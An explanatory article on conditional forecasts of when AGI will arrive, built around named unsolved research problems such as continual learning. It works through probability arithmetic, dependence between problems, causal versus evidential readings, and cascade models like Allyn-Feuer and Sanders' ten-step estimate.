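# Forecasting when AGI will arrive from the solution of named subproblems

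## What a conditional forecast of AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Most public forecasts of AGI give a year, or a span of years. Some forecasters take another route. They name a research problem that current systems have not overcome, and state how likely AGI is within some number of years once researchers solve it. This is a conditional forecast. With invented numbers, one might run: if researchers solve continual learning, AGI follows within five years with probability 70%. (Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends, and to retain the lessons.)

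Real forecasters seldom fill in all the blanks. The closest current example starts one step later, from a modest form of AGI. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a question by casens on Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, asks how long it will then take to create the first superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability. "Weak" AGI here means a single system that passes four fixed tests, which is much less demanding than automating all human work. In mid-2026, the pooled median of the question's 357 forecasters was 28.1 months. This means that if someone builds a weak AGI, superintelligence follows within 28.1 months with probability 50%. The forecast doesn't include a date for weak AGI, so a forecaster who expects it in 2027 and another who expects it in 2045 could give the same answer.

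Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, gave a plain date forecast rather than a conditional one in October 2026, when he said he expects AGI in two to three years, or roughly 2028 or 2029 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). The range has no probability attached, so the forecast is hard to score, and an outsider can't tell from it what has to happen first.

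That matters most when the forecast changes. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) follows Hassabis's forecasts through the year. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years and called computing power the biggest bottleneck. Two months later he said three to five years, give or take one, and by October he said two to three. Kanchwala adds that other outlets quote longer windows from earlier in 2026, so the exact path is in dispute. One reason 澎湃新闻 gives for the change is the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs, but it does not explain how progress in drug discovery affects when AGI will arrive.

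The forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* quotes an earlier interview in which Hassabis listed what AI still lacked. He named reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a task into nested smaller tasks), long-term memory, consistent performance, and the ability to invent scientific conjectures as well as prove existing ones. Right afterwards he said AGI was probably three to five years away. The post calls the list and the date hard to reconcile, and proposes that people forecast each missing capability separately. It suggests, as a guess, that most people would then arrive at later dates for AGI. The complaint is fair because Hassabis gives the list and the date without connecting them, and a conditional forecast attempts to make that connection.

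### Reading the probabilities

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing, counting only the cases where another has happened. Suppose a traveller makes 60% of their flights overall, but 95% on days when the airport train runs. The 95% is conditional on the train running, and it could be the same whether the train ran every day or twice a year. Working out the overall chance from it therefore also requires knowing how often the train runs. Similarly, a forecast of "AGI within five years of solving continual learning" gives no calendar date unless the forecaster also predicts when continual learning will be solved.

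Since nobody knows these dates, forecasters spread their probability over many years and report a few points from that spread. The median is the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%, with the other 50% covering later arrival or none at all. An 80% interval runs from the year by which the chance is 10% to the year by which it is 90%. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), an old expert survey, asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", allowing any year from 2012 onwards. The middle answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075, which give a median of 2040 and an 80% interval from 2022 to 2075. These numbers are only of historical interest, but the interval has a typical lopsided shape, with 18 years before the median and 35 after it.

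Metaculus gives a range of 8.45 to 117 months beside its median of 28.1 months. The chart on casens's question page labels the ends of this range as the lower 25% and the upper 75%, so half of the forecasters' probability lies outside it. At an earlier stage, when the median was about 42 months, they put 10.7% on a wait of more than fifty years and 2.1% on a wait of about a day or less. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The end of 2028 is his median. The 80% is the chance that AGI arrives at any time before the end of 2030, rather than an 80% interval, so it leaves 20% for later dates and sets no early limit.

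### Necessary problems and sufficient ones

A problem is necessary for AGI if AGI cannot arrive until it is solved, and sufficient if solving it is enough to bring AGI about. If researchers have a 30% chance of solving continual learning by 2030, and solving it is necessary for AGI, then the chance of AGI by 2030 is at most 30%. If solving it is sufficient, and AGI would follow at once, the chance is at least 30%.

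*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, another forum post, lists six necessary problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The writer holds that AGI will take as long as solving all six, and concludes that it is very unlikely within five to ten years, but declines to guess between 30 years and 120. A list of necessary problems can rule out early dates, but by itself it gives no reason to expect AGI by any particular later date. *Continual Learning* argues that the lack of that ability alone makes the arrival of AGI impossible to predict.

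A bolder claim is that solving one subproblem would be enough for AGI. In the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a sceptical forecast, one reader replied that human-like learning would be enough to produce transformative AGI by 2043. The reader argued that people can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, so a machine that learned as they do could too. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google makes a similar claim about language, which he calls an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes an open-ended range of other tasks possible.

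In a 2025 forecast for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argues that language models cannot replace employees because they lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. Whatever a model picks up about a user's taste in one session is gone by the next. He thinks continual learning is necessary, because white-collar work will stay much as it is without progress on it. He also thinks it is close to sufficient, because copies of one system could learn every job in the economy at once and pool what they learn. Such a system might quickly become a superintelligence even if researchers found no further improvements to the algorithms.

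Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that he too has a median of roughly 2032 for drastic change. He agrees with the second half of Patel's argument, at least if the learning does not take too much computing power. In his view, a machine that learned from as few examples as a person does, using about as much computation as a brain, would almost immediately be far beyond human level. But he expects AI to automate AI research before it learns that efficiently, and he thinks something other than learning on the job is holding the models back on most useful tasks. Greenblatt therefore treats human-like learning as sufficient for drastic change but not necessary. If several years passed with no progress on it, Patel would have to push his date back a long way and Greenblatt much less, a difference that their medians don't show.

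Most forecasters who name one decisive problem don't mean that solving it would be strictly sufficient for AGI. Khoja and Hiscott think AGI needs one breakthrough, in continual learning, and that ordinary engineering will deal with the other weaknesses, so the breakthrough is sufficient only if that engineering also gets done. A conditional forecast allows for this with a number of years and a probability. The years allow for the work that remains after the breakthrough. In the invented example, the remaining 30% of the probability covers the chance that this work takes longer than expected or that the list of problems left something out.

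### How the definition of AGI sets the list

No problem is necessary for AGI in general, only for AGI under some definition, and forecasters use several.

Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He proposes the Einstein Test, which would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and check whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Khoja and Hiscott use a definition that Khoja and others published in 2025, under which AGI matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive abilities, combined into a numerical score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, much as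 OpenAI's founding charter does. "High-level machine intelligence", the term used in many expert surveys, is stricter and requires machines to outperform people at every task. "Transformative AGI" means AI that does nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

None of the ten abilities that Khoja and Hiscott score is physical, so a system could meet their definition of AGI without any progress in robotics, and robotics does not belong on their list of subproblems. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* defines AGI as able to do nearly all valuable tasks "at human cost or less". Those tasks include nursing and plumbing, so the paper makes cheap, good robots a separate step, and the cost condition means that the price of computing matters too. The same research results could therefore complete the first list and leave years of work on the second.

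Robotics may not be a separate problem from continual learning. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel points out that people need very little training to do useful work with today's robots by remote control. He infers that the hardware is good enough and that a machine that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. If he is right, a forecaster who lists both continual learning and robotics has counted much of the same difficulty twice, although someone would still have to manufacture the robots cheaply.

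The choice of target can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". They note that the framing of the question can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Under some definitions, AGI may already be here. Musser writes that OpenAI suggested AGI may have arrived or become imminent with the release of its Astra model in September 2026. Agüera y Arcas thinks it came with the first large language models, which were general though not yet very capable. On his view, no subproblems remain to be solved and there is no arrival date to forecast. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, since Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, still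 reach very different conclusions.

### Three forms, and why people use them

Conditional forecasts of AGI take three common forms. Some forecasters name a single problem whose solution they expect to lead soon to AGI or something like it, as Patel does with continual learning. Others list every step that AGI requires and multiply their probabilities, as in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. A third group measures how far current systems fall short of a target, estimates how long each gap will take to close, and adds up the times.

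A conditional forecast takes more work than naming a year and gives critics more to attack. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce* offers one reason to make one anyway, while expressing unease about giving probabilities at all. A single probability combines questions the forecaster has thought hard about with questions the forecaster has no model of, such as how many people will be doing original research on AGI in fifteen years, and nobody can separate the two from the number alone.

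Forecasting subproblems separately shows where two people disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, also replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast page, going through his milestones one at a time. Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and Kokotajlo expected something comparable at about the same time. Their only serious disagreement, he concluded, was over continual learning, where Patel's median was 2032 and his own was the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expects that once AI does the coding at an AI company, research will speed up so much that ideas which feel like 2032 arrive within the year. Their disagreement about when AGI will come was therefore about whether automated coding speeds up research, and people can look for evidence on that long before 2032.

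Kokotajlo's reasoning also illustrates why a high conditional probability of AGI does not show that the named problem is what holds AGI back. In his story, continual learning is solved late, after AI has taken over much of the research. Its solution would be a sign that research was already moving very fast, and AGI would follow soon partly for that reason. If human researchers found the same solution at today's pace, the wait for AGI could be longer.

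Kokotajlo had a similar exchange with Thane Ruthenis under Ruthenis's sceptical essay *A Bear Case*. The two settled on what Kokotajlo called a "double crux", a question on which a change of answer would change either one's wider view. Their question was about general-purpose, long-horizon agency, meaning whether an AI can stay on track through a long and unfamiliar project. Both took this to be the key dimension of progress, and measurements can narrow their disagreement about it. Kokotajlo thought that models had probably been improving along it for years and would continue to. Ruthenis expected each extension of the horizon to require steeply more computing power, without the models ever acquiring the general skill.

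A conditional forecast also commits the forecaster in advance to what evidence would change it. Sarma and colleagues urge governments to make similar commitments in their own planning. They say planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research. A forecaster who gives only a date can say that almost any event is consistent with it, and that claim is hard to dispute.

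A trigger is useful only if people can tell when it has happened, and research problems rarely end on a particular day. Patel expects companies to release a broken early version of continual learning first and a working one some time later, because they have every incentive to release new techniques quickly. He doesn't expect a laboratory to announce that it has solved the problem. The forecaster therefore has to say beforehand which version counts, using a resolution criterion, which is an observable test of whether the trigger has happened. Patel's criterion, drawn from his own work, is that after six months on the job, an AI video editor should understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would.

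## How a probability by a date is calculated from unsolved problems

Once forecasters have chosen a resolution criterion, they can turn a conditional forecast into the probability of AGI by a given date. They need a probability distribution over the dates when researchers might solve the problem, another over the lag between the solution and AGI, and the probability that AGI arrives with the problem still unsolved. The arithmetic is easy, and most of the difficulty comes from how these quantities depend on one another.

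### One problem

Let S be the year in which researchers solve the problem, L the lag, and T the year in which AGI arrives, all counted from today. If the solution comes in year s, AGI arrives by year t only if the lag fits into the t − s years that are left. So the forecaster multiplies the chance of each solution date by the chance that the lag fits, adds up the products, and then adds the cases in which AGI arrives without a solution:

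P(T ≤ t) = Σ P(S = s) × P(L ≤ t − s | S = s) + P(S > t) × P(T ≤ t | S > t)

The sum runs over all solution dates s up to t, and the vertical bar means "given that". The formula divides the possible futures into groups that don't overlap, and weights the chance of AGI in each group by the group's probability. It also covers the unusual case in which AGI arrives by another route and then solves the problem itself, which counts as a negative lag.

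Here is an example with invented numbers, for AGI by year 5:

| When researchers solve the problem | Chance | Chance of AGI by year 5 in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 2 | 40% | 60% | 24.0% |
| Years 2 to 5 | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Not by year 5 | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 32.1% |

The 60% is higher than the 25% because an early solution leaves at least three years for the lag, while a later one leaves at most three. The 2% means this forecaster thinks solving the problem is almost necessary for AGI. If the forecaster thought it strictly necessary, that figure would be zero and the total would be 31.5%. Another forecaster could accept the 60%, the 25% and the 2% but expect slower research and give the three rows chances of 10%, 20% and 70%. That forecaster's total would be 12.4%.

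The forecaster can also use the table to update the forecast when news arrives. If researchers solve the problem by year 2, the probability of AGI by year 5 rises from 32.1% to 60%. If they don't, it falls to 13.5%, because only the last two rows remain possible. Those rows held 60% of the probability and contributed 8.1 percentage points to the original forecast, and 8.1 / 60 = 13.5%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible new forecasts average to the original one (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 13.5% = 32.1%). They must, because a forecaster who expected the news to raise the forecast on average would have reason to raise it now.

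Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a forecast of this kind in early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. If one did, he expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He didn't say what his probability would be if no AI won, but by the averaging rule it would be 23.7%. This fall is small because the larger rise was unlikely. An AI reached the gold standard in 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet.

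A forecast can also fall because time passes without success. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson ignores the state of AI research and reasons from how long ambitious research efforts tend to take. As of the end of 2020, his central estimate was an 8% chance that software able to do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human would exist by the end of 2036. If no such software exists by the end of 2025, the estimate drops to 4.6%, because fewer years are left and five more years of failure are some evidence that the task is hard.

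### All of the problems, or any of them

With several problems, it matters whether AGI needs all of them or only one. If it needs all of them, AGI waits for the last solution:

T = max(S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ) + L

If researchers solve three problems in years 3, 5 and 9 and the lag is two years, AGI arrives in year 11. Solving the first problem a year sooner would not change that date, because the last problem would still be solved in year 9. If solving any one of the three problems would be enough for AGI, the maximum in the formula becomes a minimum, and AGI arrives in year 5. When the problems have different lags, the forecaster has to add each lag to its problem's solution date before taking the minimum, because the first problem solved may not be the first to lead to AGI.

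*Foom and Doom 1*, an essay on how abruptly AGI might arrive, argues that anyone who expects gradual progress has to believe that at least one ingredient of AGI will be slow to supply. If one ingredient is easy to supply, they can reply that another is the bottleneck, but they can't say this about every ingredient.

Solving all of several problems takes longer than most people would guess from the separate forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of three independent problems a 50% chance of being solved by 2032, the chance that researchers have solved all three by then is 12.5%. That chance reaches 50% only when the chance for each problem reaches about 79%, which could be many years later. If solving any one of them were enough, the chance by 2032 would be 87.5%.

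Many lists include both problems that must be solved and alternatives of which only one is needed. If AGI needs problem A and also either B or C, and each has an independent 70% chance of a solution by some date, the chance that researchers have what they need by then is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), or 63.7%. If work on one problem cannot start until another is solved, the forecaster has to add their durations instead of taking the longer one.

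### Problems that stand or fall together

Suppose AGI needs solutions to three problems, each with a 70% chance of being solved by a given date. If the problems are independent, the chance that all three are solved is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3%. If one discovery would solve all three, and none can be solved without it, the chance is 70%. It could be as low as 10% if success on one problem came at the expense of the others. Each problem has a 30% chance of remaining unsolved, so if no two ever failed together, the chance of at least one failure would be 90%. The three separate probabilities therefore only narrow the answer to between 10% and 70%.

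In AI, solutions to the problems are probably mostly positively correlated, since the same computing power, researchers and money go into all of them. In a simple model of this, the field is equally likely to be moving fast or slowly. Each problem has a 90% chance of being solved by the date in a fast field and a 50% chance in a slow one. Within either kind of field, the problems are independent. Each problem still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all three are solved is now the average of 0.9³ and 0.5³, which is 42.7%.

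A forecaster can reach the same 42.7% by multiplication, as long as each probability takes account of the earlier successes. The first problem has a 70% chance of being solved. Solving it is evidence that the field is moving fast, so the second has a 75.7% chance, and after two solutions the third has an 80.6% chance. Multiplying 70% three times gives the wrong answer only because it ignores this evidence. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* uses this rule for a chain of events in which each requires the one before: p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A). He describes it as an identity, like the expansion of (a + b)². It holds however the steps depend on each other, so a critic has to dispute the probabilities or the claim that each step is required.

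Davidson's report shows how much assuming that subproblems are independent can change a forecast. He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance that something will happen when all one knows is how often it has failed to happen so far. For a single problem that researchers worked on without success for 64 years, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of a solution by 2036. If AGI requires solving two such problems and they are independent, the chance of AGI by then is 4%. With three it is 0.8%, with four 0.2%, and with five 0.03%. The chance would still be 0.8% if there had once been a thousand problems and researchers had already solved all but three, because under independence the 997 solutions are not evidence about the remaining problems. Davidson calls the assumption "aggressive" for that reason.

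He also finds that a long list of requirements does not by itself make AGI unlikely soon. In another version of his model, he fixes the chance of AGI within the first hundred years of research and assumes only that at least one requirement is still open in 2020. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.2% with one requirement and 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because a long list makes success in the first decades very improbable, so more of the fixed total has to fall later. The tiny probabilities in the Laplace example come from the further claim that several independent problems remain unsolved, which the forecaster has to defend separately.

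It is hard to tell how much dependence forecasters assume. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked machine-learning researchers when they expected various milestones and human-level machine intelligence. People who expected the milestones early were no more likely to expect human-level intelligence early (p = 0.695 in one statistical model and 0.785 in another). This suggests that few respondents worked out their date for human-level AI from their dates for the milestones. It doesn't show that the milestones are unrelated to human-level AI, because the comparison is between people, and any one of them might still change their date for human-level AI if a milestone were reached tomorrow.

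Forecasters can write such assumptions down as a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from each uncertain quantity to those it directly influences, with a table of conditional probabilities for each quantity. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, built a web application that used such a network. Users entered separate beliefs about, for instance, how long computing power would keep growing, how much a model of the brain would need, and how likely a nuclear war was. The network combined these beliefs into a forecast of AI. For many users, the scenario they had thought of as the main one received less than half of their total probability.

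Bayesian networks can require many judgements, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes as one of their limits. Ten problems, each either solved or unsolved by a given date, have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes, too many to judge one by one. The model of a fast or slow field needs only 21 probabilities for the same ten problems, but only because it assumes that a single shared cause explains all the dependence among them.

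### Allowing for problems that are not on the list

A list of subproblems can be incomplete. If the three independent problems at 70% turn out to have a fourth beside them, also at 70%, the chance of solving them all falls from 34.3% to 24.0%. A forecaster who can't name the fourth problem can still allow for it with a remainder:

P(all obstacles overcome) = P(all named problems solved) × P(no unnamed obstacle remains | all named problems solved)

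In the example, the factor for the remainder is 70%, so the result is 0.343 × 0.7, or 24.0%. Another forecaster might think the list has a 70% chance of being complete and that, if it isn't, researchers have a 30% chance of solving the missing problems in time. The factor would then be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 79%, and the result would be 27.1%.

Adding the fourth problem should lower the total only if its difficulty isn't already counted in the other three. In the comments on Nielsen's essay, a reader objected that anyone could reduce the final probability by inserting another required step. Nielsen answered that splitting a step changes nothing, since the probabilities of the two parts must multiply to the probability of the whole. The reader reasonably replied that people don't behave that way. Nielsen had given one step a range of 20% to 90%. Splitting it in two and giving each half that same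 range would have changed the range for the whole to 4% to 81%. So before adding a remainder, a forecaster should check whether the 70% for a named problem already includes some of the same difficulty.

Another approach is to leave the number of problems uncertain. If there are equally likely to be three or four independent problems, each with a 70% chance of being solved by the date, the chance of solving them all is the average of 34.3% and 24.0%, or about 29.2%. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) uses this approach in a model of how expectations about AI affect interest rates. In the model, transformative AI requires an unknown number of breakthroughs, and each month there is some chance of one, with the difficulty also uncertain. The model covers arrival dates up to 60 years away and assigns the remaining probability to transformative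 AI never arriving. Households in the model revise their beliefs each year that transformative AI doesn't arrive, but they don't count the breakthroughs so far. Counting them, which Maresca mentions as a possible extension, would bring the model much closer to a conditional forecast.

A list can also be wrong by including a problem that AGI doesn't need. Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the publisher's summary of Davidson's work, warns that forecasters who map out the steps to AGI may be mistaken about which steps it requires. The 2% for AGI without a solution in the opening example allows for this.

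Allowances of this kind matter most when the model's own answer is extreme. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make the point about calculations of catastrophic risk. An argument gives the probability of an event X only on the assumption A that the argument is sound, and the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening in that case, the risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. The same correction applies to Davidson's 0.03% for five independent problems. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the independence assumption is badly wrong, and that the probability of AGI by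 2036 would then be 8%, his central estimate. The total becomes about 0.83%, nearly thirty times higher, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the assumption is wrong. A forecast of 34.3% would change much less. Ord and colleagues add that very high probabilities need to be corrected downwards. The formula doesn't determine how big the remainder should be, and Rayhawk and colleagues warn that people tend to neglect the "everything else" category.

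### What "given that the problem is solved" means

There are two possible reasons why the probability of AGI by a certain date would be high if a subproblem were solved. The solution may bring AGI closer (the causal reading), or an early solution may be a sign that the whole field is moving fast and that AGI would have come soon even without it (the evidential reading).

The fast and slow fields show how strong the evidential effect can be. Suppose that solving a certain problem does nothing to bring AGI closer, and that the field is equally likely to be fast or slow. The chance of AGI by year 5 is 60% in a fast field and 10% in a slow one, which makes 35% overall. The chance that researchers solve the problem by year 2 is 90% in a fast field and 50% in a slow one. If they solve it, the chance that the field is fast rises from 50% to 64%, and the chance of AGI rises to 42%. If they don't,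 the chance of AGI falls to 18%. The gap between 42% and 18% arises only because the solution is evidence that the field is fast. If a donor paid for the same solution and left the field otherwise unchanged, the chance of AGI would stay at 35%.

Statisticians write P(AGI | solved) for the probability after observing a solution and P(AGI | do(solved)) for the probability after someone brings one about. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* illustrates the difference with a 2022 market on nuclear war. Traders put the chance of a nuclear launch at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and their prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. These prices are consistent with two explanations. Traders may have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between aircraft and then escalation, or that only aggressive leaders would declare one and that such leaders would take other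 dangerous steps as well.

Progress toward AGI can also cause a subproblem to be solved. In Kokotajlo's story about continual learning, AI that is already close to AGI does the research that solves the problem. Forecasters can exclude some of these cases by asking whether the subproblem will be solved well before AGI arrives. But as Dynomight points out about a similar remedy, putting the events in order doesn't rule out a hidden cause of both.

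Even when a solution brings AGI closer, the conditional probability may overstate the effect. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* describes a hypothetical law that would raise the chance of some event from 5% to either 8% or 10%, with equal probability. The government studies the effect first and passes the law only if it is the larger one. A perfect market then gives the event a 10% chance if the law passes, whereas passing it without the study would give 9% on average. AI companies may choose research problems similarly, investing heavily in an approach only after early results suggest that it will lead to major advances. The solutions forecasters see would then be the more consequential ones.

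Someone who only wants to know when AGI will arrive can use the evidential reading, because signs that the field is moving fast are as useful to them as causes. A government deciding whether to fund or restrict work on a subproblem needs the causal reading. Sarma and colleagues make a similar criticism of ordinary forecasts, arguing that decision-makers who are given a 20% chance of an event learn little about whether a particular action would change it. They recommend conditional questions as the remedy, but these help only if the condition is something the decision-maker does, and most conditions in AGI forecasts are events that forecasters wait for.

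### Why the lag depends on when and how the problem falls

Both readings imply that a forecaster shouldn't use one fixed lag for every solution date, which is why the formula has P(L ≤ t − s | S = s) rather than P(L ≤ t − s). One commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* estimated that getting from an AI with an IMO gold to one that could transform research and development would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computing power, or equivalent progress in algorithms, plus a large effort to collect suitable data and feedback. That increase would take five to seven years if effective computing power grew fourfold each year, or ten to thirteen if it only doubled. The commenter said that a gold in 2023 would suggest transformative AI "well before 2030". A gold that took until 2035 would suggest slower progress in the field and therefore a longer lag.

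A late solution can shorten the lag as well. Suppose AGI also needs better memory hardware, which will be ready in year 4. If researchers solve the named problem in year 1, AGI is still at least three years away, but if they solve it in year 6, the hardware will already be available. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the other work gets done before the problem is solved.

The probability of AGI also depends on how the problem is solved. Several readers of Christiano's bet thought that a purpose-built program could win gold by combining a geometry solver with tools for certain types of equation, and would be little use for anything else. A gold won that way would be almost no evidence about AGI, while a gold won by a general-purpose system could justify a large update. The 60% in the opening example may be an average over these two kinds of solution. If two thirds of early solutions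 would be general methods, with an 80% chance of AGI by year 5, and one third would be narrow ones, with a 20% chance, the average is 60%, but the forecast should change to 80% or 20% once it is known which kind of solution was found.

A solution is also weaker evidence when forecasters have already seen the progress leading up to it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the 2025 gold medals gave little new information to anyone who had followed the field, because AI systems were already performing at about that level. In May 2025, Google had announced that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from the US olympiad. Christiano's jump from 25% to 40% was meant for someone who learned the result all at once in 2022. A forecaster who had been raising the probability with each step would have had little reason to raise it further when the medal came.

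## Multiplying the chances of required steps

A cascade is a forecast made by multiplying the conditional probabilities of required steps. Most disputes about cascades are over whether every step is necessary and whether each probability is fully conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

### Two early models

In a 1993 essay, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed that machines would outgrow human intelligence and end the human era, an event he called the Singularity. Around 2010, Nielsen turned Vinge's story into a chain of three events and asked what probabilities a reasonable person could give them, without arguing for particular values. He argued that nobody understood brains or machine intelligence well enough to be very sure either way, so anyone who gave human-level AI a 1% or 99% chance was overconfident. He mentioned a 1960 experiment in which people who were certain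 they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

| Event | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A: people build human-level AI within 100 years | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| B: given A, the AI rapidly makes itself far more intelligent than people | 10% to 90% | 20% to 80% |
| C: given B, the world changes beyond recognition | 20% to 90% | 30% to 80% |
| Product | 0.2% to 73% | 1.2% to 51% |

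These ranges are too wide to be much use as a forecast, but they show how much a sceptic has to believe. To arrive at 0.2%, a sceptic must take the most pessimistic reasonable view of all three events, and Nielsen thought that position would take considerable effort to defend.

The low end also depends on whether every step in the chain is required. One of his readers pointed out that event B might be unnecessary, because human-level minds that ran as software could be copied without any schooling and could run faster than people, which might transform the economy on its own. Without B, and with the other ranges unchanged, the moderate range becomes 6% to 64%, so including B cuts the low end to a fifth of what it would otherwise be.

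The Uncertain Future, the web application that Rayhawk and colleagues presented in 2009, asked users for many more judgements. Besides the questions on computing power and nuclear war, its *Frequently Asked Questions* describes questions about how likely it is that human-level AI is possible at all, and how much neuroscience and brain scanning a working software model of the brain would require. Others covered AI designed from a theory of intelligence instead of copied from the brain, and ways of producing cleverer human researchers, such as selecting embryos over several generations.

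For most quantities, users had to give both a best guess and a degree of uncertainty, which the application used to draw a log-normal curve. This curve has a single peak and a long upper tail, and it suits quantities that people may misjudge by a factor of ten or a hundred. The application showed expert opinions beside the questions, so a user who knew nothing about nuclear risk could use an expert's view.

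The model then ran forward in time until it reached human-level AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070. The risk of catastrophe lowers the chance of reaching AI because a catastrophe can end a run before AI arrives. With invented numbers, a 2% chance of AI arriving each year gives a 70% chance that it arrives within 60 years. Adding a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe reduces this to about 62%, even though AI research is going just as well.

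The Uncertain Future improved on a simple chain by allowing two routes to AI, but it treated the user's uncertainties about different quantities as independent. Its designers noted that a working model of the brain will need both more computing power and better scanning if it has to copy every neuron than if a coarse copy is enough. They also pointed out that technologies might all progress faster, or all progress slower, than a user expects. Because the model ignored such links, it gave too little probability to very early AI and to long stagnation.

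The designers also advised users that if the result clashed with their own overall impression, at least one of the two had to be wrong. It could be the result, because the impression might rest on information that the separate answers had missed.

### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance at 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had expected a result below 10%. Although 0.4% surprised them, they kept the calculated figure.

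Under the contest's definition, AGI must do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost and be quick and cheap to train. The authors set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including computing, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of the cost of training. They thought this generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less. They also required that such systems already be at work on a large scale by 2043. A machine as intelligent as a person, which advised governments and wrote best-selling books, would not count if it cost too much to run. The 0.4% therefore applies to a stricter definition of AGI than the usual one, and the authors were optimistic about AI progress in general.

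| Group | Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Research | They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | not needed |
| Hardware | Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Hardware | Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Hardware | Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | 99% |
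| Politics and disruption | Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% | 90% |
| Politics and disruption | AI itself does not cause or advise one | 90% | 95% |
| Politics and disruption | War does not | 70% | 90% |
| Politics and disruption | Pandemics do not | 90% | 95% |
| Politics and disruption | Economic depression does not | 95% | 98% |
| | Product | 0.4% | 41% |

The probabilities of the two research steps multiply to 24%. For the algorithms step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at four tasks on which AI had disappointed: walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm with only 302 neurons. They concluded that something fundamental was missing and that nobody could say what it was. The learning step concerns how long AGI would take to train. People take 20 to 30 years to learn a skilled job, largely through sequential practice, and a machine can't bake a hundred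 soufflés in sequence any faster than a cook can. If AGI learned in the same way and was invented in the late 2030s, it would still be in training in 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw possible solutions, including simulated practice, huge recordings of people at work, and many copies of a system pooling their experience, but they thought it more likely than not that these would fail to cover enough jobs in time.

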